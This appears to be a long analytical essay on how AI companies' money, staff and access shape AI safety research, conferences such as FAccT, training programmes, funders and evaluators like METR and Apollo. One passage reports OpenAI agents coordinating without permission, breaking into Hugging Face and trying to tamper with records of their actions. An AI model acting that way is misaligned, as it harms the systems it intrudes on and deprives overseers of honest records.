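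Chan and colleagues qualify this estimate by noting that the data are limited, that experiments might need ever more computing power, and that training runs can take three months or more. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. These qualifications allow authors who might disagree about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion to accept that it is possible and that governments should prepare, whether they put the chance at 5% or 80%.

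Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. To show how far automation has gone, the authors cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. They also cite statements from OpenAI and Google about how widely their staff use AI. They admit that such reporting is incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider making it compulsory.

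Company ideas can reach other joint texts in the same way. The reference list of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety for advanced AI, along with work by outside groups such as Apollo Research. A citation doesn't prove influence, but the companies have written much of the literature available to anyone planning research on frontier models.

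The table compares the three joint texts with the MisAnthropic Statement, which outsiders published to criticise a company.

| Text | Who wrote or signed it | What it asks for or claims | Whose conduct it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | AI experts and public figures, including leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Nobody's in particular |
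| Paper on models' written reasoning, 2025 | Two researchers who later joined OpenAI, with leaders from four AI companies and others | Developers should preserve people's ability to monitor the reasoning | AI companies' |
| Paper on AI-driven AI research, September 2026 | 22 authors, four of them with company posts | More information about automated research, ways to constrain it, and preparation for its effects | Governments' |
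| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | A non-profit, with more than 1,000 signatories | Anthropic is not safe and has weakened its commitments | Anthropic's |

The September 2026 paper lists each author's affiliations under their name, including both of Korinek's. These show that four authors have company posts, but not how many shares an author owns or where they used to work. Hinton, for example, is listed under the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, although he worked for Google until 2023.

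#### Whether company authors softened the paper

All three of the paper's main recommendations are for policymakers. Some people who do not currently work for the companies have demanded more from the developers. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop unilaterally. A recommendation to governments requires nothing of OpenAI and Anthropic until a government acts on it, whereas a call to stop unilaterally would apply to them immediately.

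But 18 of the 22 authors have no company post, and many of them may have thought that laws would work better than voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause seven months before the paper came out, which is a good reason to distrust such promises. A law could also bind a company that would have refused to sign anything. Addressing governments suits the companies in the short term, but their critics often do it too.

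Any softening is more likely to be in the proposals on information. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments and third-party auditors on how much of their research AI carries out, how fast their systems improve, how they oversee those systems, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Critics of the industry, such as Abdalla and Abdalla or Strauss and colleagues, wanted outside researchers to have direct access. A professor who is not an auditor might get nothing from the reports, although Chan and colleagues also want governments to fund outside measurement, and universities could do some of that work.

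In a case from November, four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones reports that outsiders mostly could not tell how convincing the data were. Anthropic had given an outside group access, much as Clark and Korinek's paper recommends, but the public still had to take the conclusion largely on trust.

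Company authorship is only one possible reason for the difference. Publishing detailed reports on how to automate AI research could help other developers do it faster, which Hinton and Bengio would not want. So university authors worried about an intelligence explosion might prefer confidential reports even if no company researcher had been involved.

The wording is cautious in places. The authors say that policymakers should "urgently" obtain more information but only "consider" requiring companies to provide it. A reader could suspect the company authors of adding the weaker verb, but academics who write for governments also hedge this way, especially when they disagree about details or don't know which laws are practical.

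Other passages count against the suspicion. The paper, co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. It also says that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and warns that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems could threaten existing institutions. Employees of AI companies are among the people most likely to have that access. Pachocki, Clark and Korinek put their names to these passages, though OpenAI had already published its own account of the break-in.

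The paper also does fairly well when judged by whether its proposals would place new burdens on the companies. Some developers already track how much of their research AI performs, so having to report that figure would add little burden. They would probably object more to reporting how they divide their research spending, because rivals could learn a lot from it if it leaked. The paper recommends both. If the company authors tried to protect their employers' secrets, they did not remove the request their employers had most reason to dislike. They may have had other requests dropped before publication, but only the drafts could show that.

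## Whether disclosure, funding limits and separate roles protect independence

People who want company researchers to take part under rules distinguish between sharing knowledge and making decisions. Suppose a university holds a workshop on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI engineer who has read the logs can explain what the agents did and correct a professor who has misread a graph. She can do both without paying for the event, choosing the other speakers or writing the conclusions. If people with no stake in OpenAI do those things instead, the organisers still learn most of what she can tell them, and she gains little power over the discussion.

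This arrangement may even help her, because an audience that knows OpenAI didn't pay for the room has one less reason to discount what she says. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* takes this position. It proposes many restrictions but does not call for "an absolute firewall", because academics get data by working with companies, and companies turn academic findings into products.

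The main measures, from mildest to strictest, would affect the engineer as follows.

| Measure | What it would mean for the engineer | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She tells the audience about her job and her shares | Listeners mistaking her for a neutral expert |
| Recusal | She takes no part in decisions that affect OpenAI | People with a stake settling the matter |
| Sponsorship limits | OpenAI cannot pay for the event, or cannot say how organisers spend its money | Organisers becoming afraid to offend a company they depend on |
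| Advising without writing | She answers questions and corrects errors, but others write the report | The company choosing the conclusions |
| Exclusion | She does not attend | Any influence through the event, including the respectability it might lend OpenAI |

### How much disclosure leaves out

Disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if researchers do it. The January 2026 study *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* measured how often they do. Its four researchers, who also wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties between the articles' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, including employment, funding and papers written with company staff. They counted only ties within each journal's own disclosure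 period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

A reader could find a tie to one of the companies in 20% of the articles themselves. Public records revealed ties for 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The researchers then looked at who had judged the articles. Academic editors with recent company ties had handled 35% of the articles for which an academic editor was named, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to let the journals name them, and about 30% of these had recent ties. If each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The researchers already knew of a tie through an author or editor for 194 of the 295 articles. Applying the 51% to the other 101 would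 bring the total to about 83%, close to the published estimate of 80%. The researchers conclude that only about one article in five was independent of the companies from start to finish.

This last figure is the least reliable, because reviewers who let journals name them may not be typical. The definition of a tie is also broad. The most common kind was a past paper with a company employee, and a tie to any of the four companies counted, whichever platform the article was about. A professor who wrote a paper with someone at Google and published a study of Twitter in *Science* four years later would have a tie. Many scientists wouldn't consider that a competing interest, so the 49% is a better measure of how common contact with the companies is than of how many people hid it. In their earlier paper, the researchers attributed the lack of disclosure to the field's habits, not to deliberate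 concealment.

In other ways, the study probably undercounts editors' financial ties to companies. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also could not detect shares, consulting or unrestricted gifts.

The percentages may not apply to research on AI risk. Company staff usually name their employer on AI papers, so an undisclosed tie is more likely to be an old job, free access to a model, or shares. Shares matter far more now that Anthropic's trade publicly, and this method would miss them. Much AI safety work also appears as preprints and blog posts, which have no editor to require a disclosure.

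Disclosure rules differ even among journals that have them. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the September 2026 paper on AI-driven research about three years after leaving Google. *Science* would still have required him to disclose that job, but *Nature* might not have.

A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a company tie. If AI safety is similar, a workshop organiser who wants an experienced chair without company ties will have few people to choose from, even though most people in the field have no such ties.

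Better record-keeping would help with some of this. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals ask authors and reviewers about their ties several times during publication, share a database of the answers, and punish people who hide their ties, if necessary by retracting the paper. Retraction would be harsh for someone who forgot a small grant, but a shared database would make such mistakes rarer. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, want university laboratories and departments to report their funding to a register for the whole field, and point out that students often know little about who funds their laboratory.

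### Who steps aside

An editor who declares a company tie can still decide what gets published. Editors are supposed to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper, but in the social media study, editors with company ties had handled work by recent or current co-authors in 11% of their cases. These were only about six articles, though the study found none among editors without ties.

FAccT, one of the two main conferences on AI ethics, has a similar problem when it chooses its sponsors. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that two of the six members of FAccT's executive committee had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. So did 18 of the 72 members of its steering committee, the larger body that votes on disputed sponsors. Young and colleagues report that other members had received company grants or worked for companies in the past.

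Under FAccT's voting rules, a vote to reject a sponsor counts only if more than half of the steering committee, at least 37 people, takes part. If exactly 37 members voted and all 18 with ties supported the sponsor, rejecting it would require the votes of all the other 19. If the 18 stepped aside, the remaining 54 members would be enough for a valid vote. FAccT's published procedure doesn't say whether members with ties to a sponsor should abstain.

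The committee turned down both Google and Meta in 2022, so the ties have not guaranteed that companies get their way. But recusal from a vote is an easy precaution. The conference could still draw on what the OpenAI engineer knows, which it would lose under a rule that sent her out of the room.

A committee also has to keep its records of members' ties up to date. The 2023 review lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh under the University of Edinburgh, but by 2026 she had posts at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind.

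### FAccT and its sponsors

FAccT has tried harder than most computer science conferences to limit what its sponsors can do. By 2021, according to its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, sponsors could pay only into a general fund and could not specify how the organisers spent the money. The sponsors that year included DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations.

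These rules did not help with the dispute that broke out that spring. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its Ethical AI team and a co-founder of FAccT, after disagreements over diversity and over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In February 2021 it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who was helping to run FAccT's programme that year. A little over a week later the conference suspended Google's sponsorship. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* quotes one of the sponsorship chairs, Michael Ekstrand, as saying that Google's money "would not be in the best interests of the community". Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit* reports that Google said it fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential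 documents.

FAccT's organisers didn't accuse Google of interfering with the programme, which the rules were meant to prevent, and the conference accepted Gebru's disputed paper that same week. Ekstrand said that Google's sponsorship would also impede the conference's strategic plan, but didn't explain how. A general fund can stop a sponsor from choosing speakers, but the sponsor still gains respectability by being there.

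The suspension was also incomplete, because DeepMind, which Google owns, remained a sponsor. The next year the steering committee again rejected Google as a sponsor, but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspect that such votes mostly exclude companies that have recently been in the news, while similar companies are accepted. They doubt that detailed criteria would solve this problem and think such criteria might create new ones.

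#### What company money pays for

In 2022 FAccT received $365,000 from sponsors, of which $260,000, or 71%, came from companies. It spent $270,000, slightly more than the companies gave, on travel and accessibility grants and on a programme that supported under-represented scholars and a community speaker. To replace the companies' money with registration fees, FAccT would have had to collect about 2.4 times the $187,000 it received in fees.

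The review slightly overstates how much FAccT depends on sponsors for essential costs. It puts those costs at $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than the fees brought in. But the items it calls essential add up to $336,500, about $150,000 more than the fees. The larger figure seems to include $50,000 for invited speakers, which the review elsewhere treats as optional. Foundations gave $105,000 in 2022, and a one-off gift from the Association for Computing Machinery, the conference's parent body, provided another $223,000. Without company money that year, FAccT could have covered the essentials and about two-thirds of the grants, but would have had nothing left for catering or invited speakers.

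Barocas and Hildebrandt also give reasons for not simply asking foundations for more money. Many foundations get their money from fortunes made in industry and invest in companies that the conference might want to avoid. The conference would also compete for that money with campaign groups that cannot take it from companies. And sponsorship works a little like a tax on the firms that cause many of the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is imperfect because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, are usually thanked in public and can stop paying when they dislike the results. According to the review, a conference that depends on its sponsors may find it hard to refuse them.

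Sponsors still receive benefits. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, as of August 2026, offers those who pay $75,000 eight free places, a large logo and thanks from the stage. Sponsors who pay $30,000 or more also get the contact details of attendees who have agreed to share them. Sponsors can't buy a place on the programme, and FAccT doesn't support their recruitment or promotional events. But the contact details are useful for hiring, and the review lists a recruitment advantage among the risks of sponsorship.

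FAccT's sponsorship policy has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. The organisers now present the conference's projected budget to its members at an annual meeting. But in 2023 the steering committee had to vote on every new sponsor, and now it votes only if at least two members object. FAccT could borrow a rule from EAAMO, a related conference on fair access to opportunities, which reserves the right to return money as well as to decline it. This would help if organisers learned something troubling about a sponsor after accepting its money.

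#### What FAccT's participants want

At FAccT's 2025 meeting for members, someone raised concerns about company funding and received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, found that opinion was more divided than the applause suggested. They let people propose statements about the conference and vote on them anonymously online over about five weeks, and 128 took part.

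| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT should take no sponsorship from big corporations | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| It should take industry money, but only the minimum it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| It should invite more industry visitors but not give them a platform | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| It should rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

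The last row shows why the issue is difficult. Hardly anyone wanted to end the grants, and company money was about equal to them in 2022. People who want to refuse company money need to say where else the funding would come from.

Another statement, which 72% supported, combined a call for FAccT to scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers with a call for more attention to people and topics outside the US and Europe, so it is impossible to tell which part people were voting for. No more than 50 people voted.

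Dudy and colleagues recruited participants through the conference's mailing list and Slack workspace. The 128 participants equaled about 6.5% of the members of its main Slack channel. People with strong views may have been more likely to vote, and a determined person could have voted twice from different devices. The results are therefore a rough guide, but a better one than an ovation, because people who stay seated during an ovation can't explain why.

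### When the company supplies the facts

Academics can also write a study themselves while the company only provides access. Whether this protects their independence depends on what else the company controls, as a dispute over hiring software shows.

Pymetrics sold software that ranks job applicants by how closely their results on games and tests match those of an employer's successful staff. It paid a team from Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to audit the software, and let the team see its source code. The team found that the software met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination. Under this rule, if 60% of men pass a test, for example, at least 48% of women should pass too. FAccT published the audit in 2021.

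Young and colleagues treat the Pymetrics audit as a clear example of research with a conflict of interest. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the company had set the criteria for the audit. The authors disclosed this in the published paper and said that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. But FAccT's reviewers, who judge papers without seeing the authors' names, may not have known who had paid for the audit. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper, though Young and colleagues don't claim that he influenced the decision.

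They doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, but they offer no evidence for this. Their objection to the criteria is stronger. The audit may have been accurate and still have tested only what Pymetrics wanted tested. The four-fifths rule doesn't cover whether the games predict job performance or whether rejected applicants can appeal. Disclosure let careful readers see the arrangement, but it couldn't broaden the audit, and it didn't stop the company from calling the audit independent.

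Young and colleagues disclosed their interests too. One of them had interned at Microsoft in the previous two years, and they knew the founder of a company that competed with Pymetrics. Because the facts about the paper's authors and funding are public, readers can take them into account and check the argument for themselves.

#### The 2020 election studies

Meta gave academics a larger role in a project on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election, but an independent observer who followed the project called it "independence by permission". According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, the two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta. They could choose their colleagues only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta programme, and every experiment needed Meta's approval.

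The researchers published their plans in advance to show that they weren't picking convenient results afterwards. But while they were collecting data, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content people saw. The journals' reviewers and editors did not know this when they assessed the papers. Meta may have had good reasons to fight harmful content during an election, but the measures could make the papers misleading about how the platforms normally worked, even if the academics wrote every word themselves.

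The standard of proof also mattered. In one experiment, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. If leaving had no real effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 1.5% of the time, which normally counts as significant. The researchers were testing many outcomes at once, so they rightly applied a correction, which raised that probability to 7.6%, too high to count as significant. But in an earlier study that looked for benefits to users' well-being, Meta staff had accepted anything below 10%. A company that uses a lenient test for benefits and a strict one for harms will make its product look safer than it is, even if each test is defensible.

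A developer could cause similar problems in AI research. Suppose OpenAI let a group of professors test a model for deceptive behaviour and updated its filters halfway through. The professors might credit the model with an improvement that came from the filters. To prevent this, they would need a fixed version of the model or a full record of changes, and both sides would need to agree before the tests began on what counted as success and failure. The professors would also need the right to add questions that OpenAI had not thought of or did not like.

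#### Rules for the evidence itself

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes several rules that would limit a company's control over the facts:

- Journals would ask whether a company saw the results before it decided to go ahead with a joint study. If it did, it could have dropped the studies that went badly.
- Companies would have to register their studies and get approval from an independent ethics board before publishing research on people. Outsiders could then count the studies that never appeared.
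- Governments would require companies to release internal research after a set time, or at least to list the experiments they had run.
- Researchers would apply for sensitive data to a board with no ties to the companies, and would analyse it in a secure facility so that users' privacy was safe.

The first two would transfer to AI fairly easily, but many tests of AI models involve no human participants, so an ethics board would have no reason to review them. A register would still help, because if OpenAI registered ten tests of a safeguard and published the results of five, readers would at least know to ask about the others.

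Compulsory release is harder because, as the paper acknowledges, companies might respond by doing less research on harm. That would be a serious loss if the research would have led them to fix a problem. Releasing a list of experiments without the results carries less of that risk. It would also be safer in AI, where full test results might show someone how to break into a computer system.

The paper also proposes that governments set up a panel on information technology modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly reports on what climate scientists know. The panel would assess the research independently and press companies for data. It would also consider competing interests among its own members and in the studies it reviewed. If it worked as intended, company researchers could answer its questions without deciding its conclusions. But a panel on AI would still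 depend on developers for much of its evidence unless governments gave it a legal right to the developers' records.

### What exclusion would cost

The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control is the best-known precedent for limiting an industry's influence. It requires governments to protect their health policies from the commercial interests of tobacco companies. Its guidelines advise officials to meet the companies only when necessary to regulate them, and to be open about those meetings.

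The treaty is less absolute than people who cite it sometimes suggest. It covers how governments make policy, not whom universities invite to conferences. The guidelines also allow officials to ask companies for information. A similar rule for AI might let OpenAI give evidence to a panel in public but bar it from paying the panel or helping to write its recommendations. Many supporters of the middle position would be happy with such a rule.

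The reasons for the tobacco treaty also apply only partly to AI. Health officials want people to stop smoking, so they need little advice from tobacco companies on how to make cigarettes. Most governments want people to use AI safely, and AI developers' staff know a great deal about making it safer. Workshops that excluded everyone who works for an AI company would also lose critics of the industry such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

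People most worried about catastrophe may find the tobacco comparison too gentle, since cigarettes do not threaten to kill everyone. If Remmelt Ellen is right that safety researchers mainly help companies build dangerous systems faster, what they can teach a workshop contributes to the harm. No rule about disclosure or voting would satisfy him. The middle position depends on outsiders being able to use what company researchers tell them to make AI safer, and someone who rejects that premise has good reason to prefer excluding those researchers.

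Anyone who accepts the argument for including company researchers can still exclude the companies' money. FAccT would have needed another $260,000 in 2022 to do without company funding, and a few foundations or universities could provide that much. But nobody outside OpenAI could have replaced an engineer who had read its logs.

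## How training programmes, funders and evaluators handle their ties to the companies

Foundations could replace much of the money that companies give to conferences, but some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in those companies. Training programmes also depend on the companies, which supply mentors and hire graduates, and evaluators need access to the companies' models. As Transformer explains, American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most safety organisations rely on private donors who worry about advanced AI. Those donors may soon include thousands of Anthropic employees.

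### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, runs a job board listing roles it thinks could help with the world's most important problems. The board has long included jobs at frontier developers. Remmelt Ellen privately complained to the nonprofit's staff that the board did not warn applicants about the companies' risky behaviour. Nine months later, he published *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*.

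The argument became public in July 2024, when Raemon (2024) published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* on a forum. Raemon did not contact 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit, first because he had found private discussion of such matters "more paralyzing than helpful". The post accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI provided nowhere near that much, and disbanded the team when its leader, Jan Leike, left. It had also made departing staff promise not to criticise it, so outsiders could not take their silence as approval.

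Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they understood its culture and had a plan for dealing with it, but a job board can't check whether a reader meets those conditions.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but he said listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After bad news about OpenAI a month earlier, he had limited its listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even if OpenAI was reckless, the world was better off if nobody could steal its models.

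That is a good argument for the security jobs, because it doesn't require trusting OpenAI. The research jobs are harder to defend, since an applicant has to believe that the work will match the advertisement. Raemon read one advertisement for an alignment researcher and guessed, with 60% confidence, that the job was really about making models more capable.

Barnes said he would consider dropping a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. A public test like this is useful, but it is easy to pass, because a team could publish one good safety paper a year and spend the rest of its time on products. A team doing excellent work could also fail if the company's reviewers blocked its papers.

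Another commenter asked what the listings added, arguing that OpenAI is so famous that anyone who could do valuable safety work there would probably find its jobs without help. The board would mostly sway undecided people, the commenter said, because they trusted 80,000 Hours. Someone suggested listing the employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse separately from the rest. Someone else objected that this would be less honest than a single list with blunt warnings.

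In response to the public dispute, 80,000 Hours rewrote its warnings about the companies but kept OpenAI on its job board. Earlier news about OpenAI had already led it to change which jobs it listed.

### MATS and its company mentors

Training programmes have closer ties to the developers than a job board does. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS, a mentoring programme, had trained 446 fellows in four years, with more than 100 mentors. Some mentors work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and others for outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research. The main programme lasts 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months. A fellow can therefore spend more than a year on research that a company employee helped to choose.

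MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so fellows don't have to rely on a mentor's employer for their income. MATS has also helped create organisations that check on the developers. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, among other things. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

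About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, by the programme's own count. In this figure, a safety researcher at OpenAI and one at METR count as equal successes. Ellen would consider the OpenAI job harmful, so the figure can't settle his disagreement with the programme.

It is also unclear how many alumni work on making AI more powerful. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* drew on replies from 72 alumni, 46% of those surveyed. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied too late to be included in the statistics, and counting them would raise the share to 3 of 74, or about 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

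More than half of the alumni did not reply, and those who had left safety work may have been less likely to. MATS later estimated that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job. If 80% work in safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities. By a separate estimate, about 4.5% of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The 10% and 4.5% figures are compatible because people can also work on capabilities at smaller companies.

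A defender of MATS used invented numbers to argue that it would be acceptable for a much higher share of its participants to go on to work on AI capabilities. If 10,000 people worked on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safer, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a good argument if safety depends on the ratio. But someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of development might not think 500 more people working on safety make up for 500 more speeding it up.

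Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a forum post by an evaluation expert with no stake in any of the programmes, examined 17 of them, and Anthropic's was the only one run by a frontier developer. A company that runs its own programme can choose the research topics and hire the best fellows without going through an outside organisation. MATS at least offers fellows mentors who work elsewhere.

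The post criticises the field for spending so much on these programmes when nobody has properly studied whether they work. The lack of studies also makes it hard to judge company influence. If a MATS fellow takes a job at Anthropic, nobody knows whether a company mentor drew her there or she would have applied anyway.

People who report on the field can also have ties to it, which are hard to avoid in such a small field but easy to disclose. Before interviewing the co-director of MATS in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the podcast's host told listeners that the episode was not part of a sponsorship deal. He added that he had donated to MATS and recommended it for grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR has also received money through that fund's recommendations.

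### The case for funding outsiders

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports researchers at nonprofits and universities, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that some safety researchers should work outside the companies and get their money elsewhere. It made this argument after the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced $10 million for safety research. The fund welcomed the companies' contributions but thought the companies would favour solutions that helped them financially.

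The fund's best argument is that outsiders may find it easier to disagree with a company or say that it is acting irresponsibly. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 and its review of papers both support this. But even with a grant, outsiders who hope to work for a developer later may still be cautious.

It also says that companies neglect certain methods, a point that holds up less well today. One of its examples was research on how models withstand deliberate attacks, but this makes up about the same share of safety work published by the companies as of safety work at the main conferences. Two other examples, alignment theory and interpretability work on small models, may still need outside money, since a company gains little from studying models it doesn't sell.

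Finally, the fund argues that companies pay established researchers but don't train newcomers. Anthropic's fellowship is now an exception. The fund is also pleased that some of its past grantees went on to work with or for the companies. It wants independent researchers partly so that the companies will use their ideas, which is a different goal from keeping the field separate from the industry.

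### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

A funder's independence from the companies also depends on where its money came from. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Its founders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report published by KSL, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

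That deals with the most obvious conflict, but the nonprofit still has less to give away if Anthropic's share price falls. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whose grants depend on that price. No public dispute over a particular grant appears to have tested the arrangement.

Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, or 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since it began. The pledge is very generous, but the founders would keep the other 20%, worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. Each would therefore still have a large personal interest in the share price.

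Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its debut valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares with its own. Many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the organisations that may receive them have some time to agree on rules.

Some of this money may never arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Much of it will go to other causes. The donors' interests still matter for AI safety, because a tiny part of these sums could transform the field. A thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million.

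Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest backers, went to prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Relying on thousands of Anthropic employees carries a similar risk, because they would all have less to give at the same time if Anthropic's shares lost half their value.

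#### A grant to a critic of Anthropic

A donor's shares could affect her funding decisions. In a hypothetical case, an engineer owns $20 million of Anthropic shares and has promised 80% of them to charity. A researcher asks her for $200,000 to investigate whether Anthropic's safety tests are as good as the company claims. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the findings will be bad enough to cut the share price by 5%. The expected loss on her shares is 0.1 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $100,000.

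Because of her pledge, only $20,000 of that expected loss is her own money. The other $80,000 is money she would have given away. If she plans to donate it for malaria nets, she could sincerely believe that refusing the researcher would save lives. The pledge makes her less likely to refuse out of greed, but it also gives her a charitable reason to protect Anthropic's share price.

She could sell her shares before deciding, once she is allowed to, or let someone without Anthropic shares decide for her. Letting a colleague decide would not work inside a foundation whose whole endowment was in Anthropic shares, because all the staff's budgets would depend on the share price, even if they owned no shares themselves. Such a foundation could sell enough shares to set up a separate fund for critics, and let outsiders choose the grants.

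If the engineer says yes, the researcher also has a conflict of interest. A gift of shares would make the researcher a part-owner of the company under investigation, and a matching gift from Anthropic would add to the conflict. The researcher should sell the shares immediately and name the donor in the published study. Readers might still wonder whether the study would have been harsher without the gift, but disclosure would alert them to that possibility.

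Many critics may never apply for funding. A nonprofit that hopes for a large gift in 2027 has a reason to be polite now, even if no donor has asked it to be. A rule about how funders decide on applications would not cover these cases.

### The money evaluators accept

Evaluators face this problem more directly, because judging developers is their job. The two best-known independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have almost opposite rules. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also takes no payment for assessing developers' risks, so OpenAI did not pay for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Our norms* says Apollo generally expects its clients to pay the market price.

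| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for assessing a developer | None | Market price, which cannot depend on the results |
| Other money | No donations from developers or their employees | No miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Staff with a conflict | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports | Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it |

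Apollo wants evaluation to become an ordinary industry in which clients pay for the service. Its rules stop a client from paying more for a good result, but they can't stop a client who dislikes a result from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

AI companies give METR access to their models and a significant number of free tokens, the units of text they charge for. Donations pay for most of its other costs. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. A developer could not easily ruin METR by withdrawing the free tokens, but it could make an evaluation impossible by withdrawing access to an unreleased model.

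After Amodei proposed a central role for METR in overseeing AI companies, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but his complaint was about relationships. Some of METR's main donors have links to effective altruism, as many of Anthropic's early staff did. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff have included people from Anthropic.

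It is hard to say which way these ties would push METR. Donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, while a former Anthropic employee who still owned shares might prefer findings that made Anthropic look careful. Someone who had left on bad terms might want the reverse. Sacks's criticism is therefore difficult to test without examining a particular report, though this uncertainty doesn't prove that METR is impartial.

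METR's current staff list shows how varied the ties can be. It includes Joe Benton, apparently the researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic in September, and Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI reportedly suspected of a leak, which he denies. OpenAI might reasonably object if Greenblatt led METR's next assessment of the company. Neither METR's ban on company money nor a rule like Apollo's about financial interests would cover this, but METR's more general promise to disclose conflicts might.

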